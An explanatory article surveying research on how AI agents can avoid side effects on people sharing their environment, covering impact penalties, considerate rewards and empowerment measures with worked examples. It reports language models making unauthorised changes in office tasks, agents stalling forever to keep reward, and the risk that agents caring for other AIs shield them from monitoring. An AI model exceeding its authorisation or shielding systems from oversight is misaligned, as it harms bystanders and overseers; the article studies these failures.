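# Avoiding side effects on other agents and people who share an AI agent's environment

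## The problem and the concepts needed to follow it

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI system causes in its surroundings that its task did not call for. Suppose a robot makes a salad in a kitchen that several students share, then leaves the fridge door open. The food inside spoils, and the next student has nothing to cook with. Closing the door would have taken one more step, but the robot didn't do it because its objective rewarded making the salad and placed no value on whether others could cook. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) simulate this kitchen and argue that to act safely, an agent should consider how its actions affect the wellbeing and agency of others.

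The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that was carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians, but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. This is the best way to drive if the objective is to minimise travel time. The paper also describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Neither side effect interrupted the machine's task, and side effects of this kind are harder for designers to anticipate.

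Software agents have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised, such as commenting on a linked internal ticket after answering a customer's email. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8 per cent. Much of that share comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and the benchmark counts any change as a breach. On clear requests, the share falls to 4.1 per cent. In 7.6 per cent of all runs, people outside the workspace could see the unauthorised change. These figures measure whether changes were authorised, not whether they did harm, so they can include a harmless comment on a ticket and omit an authorised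 email that upsets a third person.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why a harmless instruction can lead to harmful side effects, and most later work starts from this explanation. An objective that covers one part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it will cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Their example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a careless change tends to undo some of that.

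### States, rewards and values

Researchers describe most proposed remedies in the terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, what is on the shelves, and whether the fridge is open. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and it moves the environment to a new state, sometimes with some randomness. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, under a rule the designer writes. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing an action in every state. When the next state depends only on the current state and the action, researchers call the setup a Markov decision process.

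Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes on the third step from now counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1. The *value function* adds all of this up. It gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that someone can expect from there on under a given policy:

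V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Suppose that in the kitchen example a finished meal is worth 20, each step subtracts 1, there is no discounting, and making the salad takes six steps. The robot earns 14 if it leaves the fridge open and 13 if it takes the extra step of closing it, so it leaves the fridge open. The next student, who wants to make the same meal, can earn 14 if the food is still good and nothing if it has spoiled. If the food spoils, the robot has gained 1 and the student has lost 14, but the robot's reward doesn't include her loss.

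### Penalising impact

The most general remedy makes no mention of the student at all. It discourages the agent from changing the world more than the task requires:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here the baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the formula with two cases. In one, a vase stands on the agent's shortest path, and in the other, the agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. A good penalty deters the agent from breaking the vase but still lets it make the omelette.

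Whether it does so depends on β. Suppose walking around the vase reduces the agent's reward by 2 because of the delay, and breaking it counts as a distance of 1. The omelette earns a reward of 50, and the broken eggs count as a distance of 3. With β at 5, breaking the vase brings a penalty of 5, which is more than the 2 lost by the detour, and the omelette still nets 35, so the agent behaves as intended. With β at 1, the agent breaks the vase because the penalty is only 1. With β at 20, the omelette nets minus 10, so the agent does nothing. Only values of β between 2 and about 16.7 produce the intended behaviour, and in a real deployment nobody knows these limits.

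Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggested, based on small simulated worlds, that a designer could start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this is safe in general. The range of useful penalty weights can be very narrow, and if the designer lowers the weight in steps that are too large, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to doing damage. Their doubt seems well founded, since the designer learns that the penalty is too low only from the damage.

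Three baselines are common. The *starting state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The choice matters a good deal when other people are present, because a poor baseline can reward the agent for interference, which means stopping people from doing what they would have done anyway.

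Two definitions of the distance have shaped the field. *Relative reachability*, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues in that 2018 work, measures how much harder it is for the agent to reach each possible state than it would have been from the baseline, and averages the losses. If the agent could reach all ten states of a tiny world from the baseline but can reach only six after pushing a box into a corner, the distance is 0.4 (ignoring how many steps each state takes). *Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes the reward the agent could earn on each, compared with doing nothing. If the agent could earn 10 on one goal and 6 on another by standing still, and the action changes these to 7 and 8, the total change is 3 + 2 = 5. Dividing by the original total of 16 gives a penalty of about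 0.31 before weighting. Gains count as well as losses, partly so that an agent cannot benefit from avoiding its own shutdown. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

Both measures track what the acting agent, the one whose objective the designer is writing, can still do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) similarly proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to carry out other tasks in the same place afterwards. Protecting the agent's abilities also protects other people's, so long as they resemble the agent. Spoiled food would hamper the robot's next salad as much as the student's, so a robot that guards its own abilities also shuts the fridge. But a tall robot can leave the salt on the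 top shelf, and a robot without allergies can leave traces of peanut on the worktop, without losing any ability of its own. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found this problem when they gave the next cook a different body from the first.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out another limitation of reachability. A state can remain reachable while someone else decides whether it comes about. If a person's door opens only when an assistant chooses to open it, the person can still end up in the next room, so counting the rooms they can reach would show no loss.

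### Side effects as a stand-in for externalities

Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the penalty's aim, avoiding side effects, is a proxy for the real goal of avoiding negative externalities. They wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person deciding, who therefore doesn't take it into account. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The student's lost dinner is another, because it left her 14 worse off and the robot counted that loss as zero.

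A proxy for harmful side effects can miss some harms and penalize some benefits. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that releases a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't fix this, because the penalty measures the waste's mass and not its toxicity. The same penalty would also discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide at no cost, which nearly everyone would welcome.

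Harm can also come from the task itself. If the robot uses the last eggs for its omelette, it has done what the task required, but the next cook has no eggs. Any penalty small enough to allow the omelette also allows this harm. A designer who cares about externalities therefore needs at least a rough guess at what the people affected may want to do. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought that systems with a rich enough model of other agents were a long way off.

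### Who may lose, and what

A *user* is a person whom the acting agent is meant to serve. Users such as the vacuum cleaner's owner also suffer side effects, but they can complain, change the settings or switch the agent off. A *bystander* is someone the agent affects but is not meant to serve. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for one manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant need not know that those colleagues exist; their lost flexibility is just part of its environment. Bystanders never agreed to the arrangement and often have no way to correct it.

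Other AI agents can also lose out, and the loss often passes to a person, as when one delivery robot blocks another and someone's parcel arrives late. Whether an AI agent's welfare should count in its own right is a separate and awkward question. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier writing on AI welfare lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as apparent harms to AI systems, while people rely on the same measures to control them. An agent that gives weight to other agents' welfare may therefore have a motive to shield them from monitoring or correction, which is a serious drawback when one model monitors another. The paper also raises the possibility that agents behave more predictably when others treat them well. A designer who tells an agent to consider "everyone" is also making a decision about oversight, perhaps without realizing it.

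The designer also has to decide what to protect. *Welfare* is how well someone's life goes, by whatever measure the designer adopts. A *goal* is a particular thing that a person is trying to do, such as cook dinner tonight. *Future options* are all the things that a person could still choose to do, whether or not she ever does them. The open fridge is an easy case because it damages all three. If the robot instead cooks the student an excellent dinner and then locks the kitchen, she is well fed and her goal for the evening is met, but she can no longer cook anything for herself. If the robot breaks the waffle iron in a house where no one eats waffles, it removes an option without changing anyone's welfare.

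The knowledge an agent needs depends on whether it is meant to protect people's welfare, goals or options. To protect welfare, it needs some account of what is good for people, and to protect goals, it needs to know or guess them. Protecting options requires less knowledge, so researchers turn to measures such as empowerment when they cannot tell what a person wants. Empowerment is roughly how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Such a measure treats the waffle iron and the front door key alike unless the designer adds something to distinguish them.

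The designer of a considerate agent must decide how to include others' prospects in its objective. The most direct way is to add a term built from their value functions. If their goals are unknown, the designer must find something measurable to use instead. The agent also needs a rule for distinguishing the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway. Because its actions may affect people in opposite ways, someone has to decide how much weight each person gets, and whether the agent should only preserve people's existing options or try to expand them.

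The problem is harder in some settings. A personal assistant can help its user at the expense of the people around him. If a system changes what people believe or want, their later approval is poor evidence that it did them no harm. Many agents can together cause damage that none of them causes alone. People who discover that an agent gives way to others may take advantage of it. A robot in a busy corridor has to handle most of these problems while moving.

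## Adding other people's prospects to the agent's reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make the kitchen robot's reward depend on the next student's prospects by adding an extra payment at the end of the task. While the agent works, it earns its ordinary reward. When it reaches a *terminal state*, in which its task is over and it can gain or lose nothing more, it also receives a number that reflects how well others can expect to do from there:

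reward before the last step = α₁ × own reward

reward on the last step = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(final state)

F summarizes other people's value functions, and γ is the discount factor. The weights α₁ and α₂ are the *caring coefficients*. The agent keeps its original objective and ignores everybody else when α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, and it ignores its own reward when α₁ is 0. Only the ratio of the two weights affects what the agent does, so it is simplest to fix α₁ at 1 and vary α₂. The F term needs to be added only once, at the end, because a value function already covers all the rewards that follow.

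Suppose a robot has finished with the only key to a storeroom. Returning it takes three extra steps, each with a reward of −1. The next person's value is −10 if the key is back in its place and −40 if she has to manage without it. Ignoring discounting, the robot gets −3 − 10α₂ if it returns the key and −40α₂ if it keeps it, so it returns the key when 30α₂ > 3, or α₂ > 0.1. In general, the threshold is the reward the agent gives up by helping divided by the other person's gain in value. A small coefficient is therefore enough to prevent harms the agent can avoid by giving up little reward, and increasing it only changes the agent's behavior when helping requires giving up more.

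The method makes the strong assumptions that other people act only after the agent has finished, that they follow fixed policies, and that the designer can neither control nor reward them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose this setup because in many real settings nobody can make people cooperate with a machine consistently, or at all. In a 2021 preprint of the same work, they suggest that a household robot working while the residents are out fits these assumptions reasonably well.

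The agent also needs some value functions to start from. The designer supplies a list of possible ones, with a probability for each. The list can describe several people, or one person whose aims are uncertain, or a mixture, and the basic formula treats all of these alike. (A variant gives each person a separate coefficient.)

### Three ways to summarise others' prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose three definitions of F. In each, V is one of the value functions on the list and P(V) is its probability:

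- Expected value: F = sum of P(V) × V(final state)
- Worst case: F = the lowest V(final state) among all value functions with P(V) above zero
- Loss only: F = sum of P(V) × the lower of V(final state) and V(starting state)

These can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot can leave the key in three places, all equally convenient for itself. There is an 80 per cent chance that Ana will be the next person to need it and a 20 per cent chance that Ben will. They come in by different doors, so they walk different distances to it.

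| Where the robot leaves the key | Ana's value | Ben's value | Expected value | Worst case | Loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the hook, where it hung at the start | −6 | −14 | −7.6 | −14 | **−7.6** |
| By Ana's door | −2 | −18 | **−5.2** | −18 | −8.4 |
| Halfway between the doors | −10 | −10 | −10 | **−10** | −10.8 |

The expected-value robot leaves the key by Ana's door because she is the more likely visitor. The worst-case robot puts it halfway, where nobody has to walk a distance of more than 10. The loss-only robot puts it back on the hook, because any other place would make either Ana or Ben worse off than before, and the robot gets no reward for making the other better off.

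Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with six agents who each want to play with a doll and enter from different points. An agent with no added term took the doll away. With α₂ at 10, the expected-value agent left the doll near the majority, and the worst-case agent put it where the player furthest from it had the shortest possible walk. The loss-only agent left the doll where it was, because moving it would have hurt one of the six.

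The choice among these versions depends partly on whether the agent should help others. The expected-value and worst-case versions both reward the agent for improving someone's prospects, while the loss version only rewards it for not damaging them. The worst-case version can guard against rare disasters, but it ignores how rare they are, so a value function with a one-in-a-million chance of being correct can determine what the agent does.

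The 2021 preprint points out that the loss-only version still lets the agent do harm if it does enough good to make up for it. For example, a robot could use up someone's milk, which lowers her value by 5, and preheat her oven, which raises it by 5. Her value ends where it began, so the robot gets no penalty. If the designer has merged several people into one value function, one person's gain can even cancel another's loss.

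### Results in the kitchen and the workshop

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the expected-value version in four kitchen scenarios, with both coefficients set to 1 and a penalty of 1 for every action. They compared it with an agent that had only its ordinary reward, and with one that considered the next cook's task but assumed it would do that task itself. The second of these follows the future-task method Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020.

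Each pair of numbers below shows the extra steps taken by the acting agent and then by the next cook, compared with doing the task from the starting state without regard to anyone else. A negative number means steps saved, and ∞ means the cook couldn't do the task.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Agent's own future value | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
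| Considerate reward | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent can close the fridge with one extra step, and both kinds of added reward lead it to do so. In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and would be enough for the agent, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the agent to disinfect, which takes two steps. In Salt, the next cook can't finish without the salt shaker. An agent that plans for its own return may put the shaker on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. In Cookies, the agent takes one step to turn on the oven, which saves the next cook two steps.

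The considerate agent never left the next cook worse off, and it took at most two extra steps. However, it had the correct value function for the next cook, including the allergy. The Peanut result shows that the reward leads the agent to use this information well, but a real robot would first have to find out about the allergy. Cookies differs from the other three results because the agent prevents no harm there. A loss-only agent would leave the oven off, since turning it on takes a step and brings no reward.

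The team studied the effect of the caring coefficient in Craft-World, a grid modelled on Minecraft. Two agents take turns to make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. With α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make its box. As soon as α₂ is above 0, the first agent drops off the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. At higher values, it leaves the key closer to the door where the second agent will come in, and eventually it carries extra materials to the factory. According to the 2021 preprint, leaving extra wood there lowers the first agent's reward by 12. The second agent gains less than that, so their average reward falls.

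This follows from the formula because, when both coefficients are 1 and there is no discounting, the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, so no other setting can produce a higher total. Suppose carrying the extra wood reduces the first agent's reward by 12 and increases the second's by 4. The first agent will carry it once α₂ exceeds 3, which lowers their total reward by 8.

Whether this is too much caring depends on who the two agents are. The average gives a robot's step the same weight as a person's, but many owners would let a robot take twelve steps to save themselves four. The comparison also needs a common unit, because multiplying all of a person's values by ten has the same effect on the agent as multiplying α₂ by ten. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that suitable coefficients may be hard to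 find.

### Using the agent's own experience as a substitute

The future-task method avoids the need for anyone else's value function. Krakovna and colleagues have the agent consider possible future tasks, each of which pays 1 for reaching a particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and Vᵢ is the value of that task to the agent if it acts optimally. The agent then receives an extra reward:

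before the end: β × (1 − γ) × sum of F(i) × Vᵢ(current state)

at the end: β × sum of F(i) × Vᵢ(final state)

In the future-task method, γ is the probability that the current task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the probability that the agent switches to a future task. When γ is 1, the agent receives no future-task reward before the end. If the designer then sets α₁ to 1 and α₂ to β, and gives each value function the combined probability of the tasks that share it, the future-task reward equals the expected-value version of the considerate reward. The future-task method is therefore a special case of the considerate reward in which the only one acting afterward is the agent itself.

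The two methods match exactly only without discounting. Without it, a future task that the agent can certainly complete is worth 1 however long it takes, so the reward is the same for a convenient shelf as for an awkward one. With γ below 1, delay lowers the value of a future task, but the agent also earns part of the extra reward during its current task, so the methods differ.

An earlier method uses the agent's own experience in a different way. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built on the deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate how much total reward will follow each possible action. Their agent trains two of them. One learns the agent's own values in the usual way. After each action, the program also constructs a version of the scene in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped places, and uses the same network to estimate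 what that position would be worth. The other network learns a weighted average of the two, and the agent uses it to choose what to do:

combined value = selfishness × own value + (1 − selfishness) × value in the other's place

One experiment tested this with a robot that shares a room with a cat. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, their positions determine which one gets hurt, so a robot that the cat has hurt can learn that the cat is in a bad position when the roles are reversed. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, because a hurt cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot.

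In the other test, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. Each earns 1.0 for the first battery they collect, 0.9 for the next, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4, while a split of five and four is worth 7.4 in total. The division was most equal when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot ended up with less than the human.

Swapping places requires no information about the neighbour's goals, and it works while both are present. But it assumes that what is good for the agent is good for its neighbour. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat wouldn't. A robot without allergies would make the same kind of mistake in the Peanut kitchen. Bussmann and colleagues also wrote the swapping procedure by hand, for one neighbour at a time, and gave the program the cat's position even when the robot couldn't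 see the cat.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid assuming that the agent and the other person have the same goals. While their agent learns its real task, it also estimates how well it could do under a set of randomly generated reward functions. To judge how an action affects someone else, the agent applies these estimates to that person's situation, compares the action with doing nothing, and averages the differences. A separate penalty applies when the agent's estimates for itself drop, much like in attainable utility preservation.

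Their test is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step, and is told nothing about vats or people. It can get stuck in a vat itself, and learns from this that being in one is bad. In a layout where the trapped person is off the direct route, an agent with only the task reward rescued nobody, while the full method succeeded in 99.8 per cent of the final training episodes. Empathic Deep Q-Learning did well mainly when the person was close to the agent's shortest path.

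The added penalty clearly helped in the simplest layout with an empty vat, where no one was in danger, raising the share of vats left standing from 0.7 to 99.2 per cent. It didn't help in a harder layout with both occupied and empty vats, where 52 per cent survived with the penalty and 56 per cent without it. Tong and colleagues say their agent has an advantage over the considerate reward because it doesn't need to obtain rewards from others. But it does need others to have experiences similar to its own, so random goals don't solve the problem of the allergic cook.

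### Counting the goals that an agent blocks

In some settings, the agent has no numerical rewards at all. *Symbolic planning* describes the world as a list of statements that are either true or false, and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define three things a planner can try to minimise:

- *Fluent side effects* are statements that the plan changes although the goal didn't require it.
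- *Goal side effects* are goals that others could have reached before and now can't.
- *Policy side effects* are cases in which someone's existing way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if another way does.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, only one goal remains blocked. Two of the three original plans still fail, because the raccoon has to take a different route to the fountain.

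Minimising change in general reduced the number of changed statements from 17 to 13, but all three of the animals' goals were still blocked. This is good evidence for measuring side effects by what they do to others, although it comes from one small, purpose-built example. In the team's other test problems, the plan with the fewest changes sometimes reduced the harm.

To minimise goal side effects, Klassen and colleagues turn the task into an ordinary planning problem with penalties. Once the planner has reached its own goal, it saves the state and searches from there for a way for each of the other agents to reach their goals, restoring the saved state each time. It incurs a penalty for every goal it gives up on, so the plan with the lowest total penalty does the least to block other agents' goals. If each goal's penalty is the probability that someone will pursue it next, this plan gives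 the next agent the best chance of success.

This calculation has no equivalent of the caring coefficient. The truck must reach the factory no matter how much damage it causes, and the calculation doesn't penalize the truck's own actions, so it would take a detour of any length to unblock one goal. The search is also slow. In the wildlife example, planning time rose from half a second to 38 seconds. In a storage problem, adding two irrelevant copies of every object raised the preparation time from about 1 second to about 50.

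The planner also accounts only for the next goal, so a cook could leave enough eggs for the next person and none for whoever comes after, and still get a perfect score. And the planner can't protect against side effects that its list of statements doesn't cover, such as a broken vase.

### Agents that never finish

The considerate agent receives its extra reward when it finishes, so it may do better by never finishing. Suppose γ is 0.9, every step gives a reward of −1, and the caring coefficient α₂ is 3. The next person's value is −8 because she has a long job ahead of her, which nobody has made harder. If the agent finishes on its next step, it gets −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (−8), or −22.6. If it wanders forever, it gets −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, which adds up to −10. The agent therefore keeps wandering, and the next person never gets her turn. A higher α₂ makes this problem worse.

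Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every optimal policy finishes with probability 1. Their Proposition 1 covers the expected-value version and requires that there is no discounting (γ = 1), that the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and that at least one policy is certain to finish. If a policy had some chance of never finishing, it would risk an endless series of losses, so its expected total would be minus infinity. A policy that always finishes has a finite total, which is better.

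The conditions are easy to break. The agent in the example discounts future negative rewards, so an endless series adds up to only −10. An agent that can wait without receiving negative rewards also has no reason to finish, and the same is true if α₁ is 0. With the loss-only version, a designer could subtract the next person's starting value, so that the final term is zero when she has lost nothing. This would remove the incentive to stay in harmless cases, but an agent that had already done damage could still avoid the penalty by staying.

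The failure is fairly easy to see in testing because the agent completes the visible part of its task and then keeps moving or waiting until the time limit. Designers can look for it by raising α₂ in steps and checking whether runs get longer without any benefit to the next person.

### Wrong value functions

Mistakes about other people's prospects are harder to notice. In the key example, suppose α₂ is 1 and the robot believes there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will need the key. The expected benefit of returning it is 0.05 × 30, or 1.5, which is less than the 3 the robot would lose by returning it, so it keeps the key. If someone does need the key, she loses 30. The robot's score doesn't show the mistake, because the robot calculates the reward added at the end from the same wrong belief. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the predicted value with how the next person actually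 got on.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that inaccurate value functions can make the agent fail to accommodate others or even harm them. In the preprint, they suggest that designers could learn the values by watching the environment, running simulations or asking many people, and then test the finished policy in varied simulations, but they didn't try any of these. A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), presents the same reward as a way to respect people with different values, but adds no experiments. The proposal still depends on someone supplying the value functions. A variant of the reward requires less information because it depends only on which skills others can still use.

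### Others who act at the same time or adapt

If other people are present during the task, a payment at the end comes too late. An agent could carry a hammer around all day, put it back before leaving and receive full credit, although everyone else had been waiting for it. The 2021 preprint therefore includes a version for simultaneous action, which adds the weighted rewards of others at every step:

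reward = α₁ × own reward + sum over others of αᵢ × their expected reward at this step

This version needs estimates of their reward functions instead of their value functions. In a simplified Craft-World where two agents worked side by side, the results depended on α₂ as follows.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | Acting agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
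| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Each threshold is the acting agent's loss divided by the other agent's gain. When the acting agent returns the key, it loses 1 and the second agent gains 90, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011. When it lets the other agent go first, it loses 8 and the other gains 8, so the threshold is 1. Caring more than that only changes who waits in this case, because the total stays the same.

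The second agent in this experiment still followed fixed rules. It took the key whenever it was available, otherwise waited for the first agent to return it, and never learned that the first agent would give way. People do learn such things, so if a robot always returns the key, they may stop keeping a spare. If the robot then fails to return it, they will lose more than its value functions predict. A designer would see the predictions start out accurate and then get worse.

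*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) models interactions in which both sides respond. It gives each agent a fixed weight on its partner's welfare, similar to a caring coefficient. When both weights are high enough, the agents keep cooperating and recover quickly from isolated coordination failures. When only one is high, the less empathic partner can exploit the other, because the caring agent's weight is fixed and it cannot withdraw.

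*Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) also uses a single number, for agents that share a physical space. At positive values, an agent behaves considerately towards the other, and at negative values, it ignores the other's preferences. The caring coefficient uses a different scale, on which zero already means indifference, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set it so that the agent deliberately reduces other people's wellbeing or agency. A designer therefore can't safely copy a setting from one model to the other.

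## Measuring what others can still do when their goals are unknown

When other people's value functions are unavailable, a designer can instead measure which skills those people can still use, how many states they can reach, or how much their actions affect what happens next. These measures give less information than value functions would about which losses matter to them.

The list of possible value functions that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use requires the most knowledge, because every function must assign a number to every state in which the agent might stop. That number can be an average over the places where the next person might start, so the exact starting place need not be known. Computing the functions requires solving a separate planning problem for each possible aim, so five people with four possible aims each would need twenty solutions.

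A list of value functions that other people might have gives the agent information about how much each loss matters. A value function can show that losing the front door key lowers the value of someone's situation by 100, while losing the waffle iron lowers it by 1. But the list may leave people out. If it covers only the office staff, the agent places no value on whether the cleaner can get in.

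### Skills that others can still start

A *skill* is a fixed way of carrying out a task, such as collecting a parcel. It consists of the states from which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use only the starting states. When the agent finishes, it receives a payment for each skill that someone could begin from there:

reward on the last step = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × sum of P(skill) × (1 if the skill can start, otherwise 0)

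P(skill) is the probability that someone will try that skill next. If all skills are equally likely, the sum is the share of skills that someone can still start.

The team tested this in a simulated mail room. The acting agent picks up the only key, collects a package, and then has to leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents, A to E, are equally likely to want a package afterwards. Only C and D can enter Room 1, everyone except E can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the Common Area. Each step reduces the acting agent's reward by 1.

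If we ignore discounting, the agent should take extra steps as long as their number is less than α₂ times the increase in the share. Choosing Room 2 instead of Room 1 raises the share by 0.4, which justifies up to 0.4 × α₂ extra steps. Going on to the Common Area raises it by another 0.2.

| Weight α₂ | Extra steps justified for Room 2 over Room 1 | Extra steps justified for Common Area over Room 2 | Where the agent left the key | Others who can use it |
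|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Room 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 5 | Common Area | 100% |

The results also imply that going to Room 2 takes the agent one or two more steps than going to Room 1, and that going to the Common Area takes one to five more than going to Room 2. So at a weight of 5, E can't collect a package because the agent saved itself at most five steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe α₂ as a budget for how much reward the agent will give up so that a skill can start, but the agent will give up the full amount only for a skill that someone is certain to need.

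This measure takes little compute, since the agent only has to check whether the final state is on each skill's list of starting states. It also removes the incentive never to finish, at least when every step is penalized, because the reward at the end can't be negative. But the designer still has to list the skills, and the measure only reflects whether someone can start a skill. If A has to walk forty steps to fetch the key, her skill counts the same as if the key were beside her.

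Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose a variant that weights each skill a person can start by its value, though they report no experiment with it. When values are negative, as they are wherever each step earns a reward of −1, the agent can score higher by preventing people from using their skills. For someone who needs eight steps to collect a parcel, that skill contributes −8 if she can start it and 0 if she can't, so the agent does better by hiding the key she needs. A designer would have to add a constant that makes every value positive.

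The agent's owner would also like to prevent some skills. The team's example is a deer that eats the plants in a vegetable garden. A negative weight on the deer's skill would give the agent a reason to build a fence. This is sensible for deer, but an owner could also use a negative weight to have the agent fence out the neighbours.

### Counting the states someone can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, do without a list of skills. Their acting agent has no task of its own. Its reward is the amount of choice that another agent, the leader, will have in the future, and they define choice in three ways:

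- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which measures in bits how hard it is to predict.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice one step ahead if every action leads to a different state.

On an open grid where someone can move in four directions or stand still, she could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. In a corridor one cell wide, she could be in any of 7, or any of 4 if she starts at its closed end. If all 25 cells are equally likely, the entropy of her position is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. The entropy is lower if she nearly always goes to the same few cells.

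The acting agent can estimate these quantities by recording which state follows which. It doesn't need rewards, demonstrations, or knowledge of the leader's available actions. It must exclude its own movements from the estimate, because otherwise it could raise the score by moving around. In the small grids, the calculation assumed that the acting agent would stand still for the next n steps.

The case for counting states comes from a theorem about agents that pursue their goals optimally. If one branch of a fork offers everything the other does and more, then for most possible reward functions an optimal agent is more likely to take the larger branch. Giving a person more reachable states is therefore a reasonable bet when their goals are unknown, but the extra states don't help someone whose only goal is on the smaller branch.

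Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments include such a case. In one grid, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the acting agent stands on a switch. When the acting agent looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps, it went to the switch and stayed on it. In another grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead end. When the acting agent looked only a short way ahead but gave later steps a lot of weight, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader from reaching the apple. This scored well by the measure because the leader has fewer places to go inside a dead end.

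Looking further ahead fixed the problem, but the team could tell which settings worked only by checking whether the leader reached the apple, so they had to know the leader's goal. A designer who doesn't know people's goals can still test for this failure by placing something desirable in a dead end and watching whether the agent blocks the way to it.

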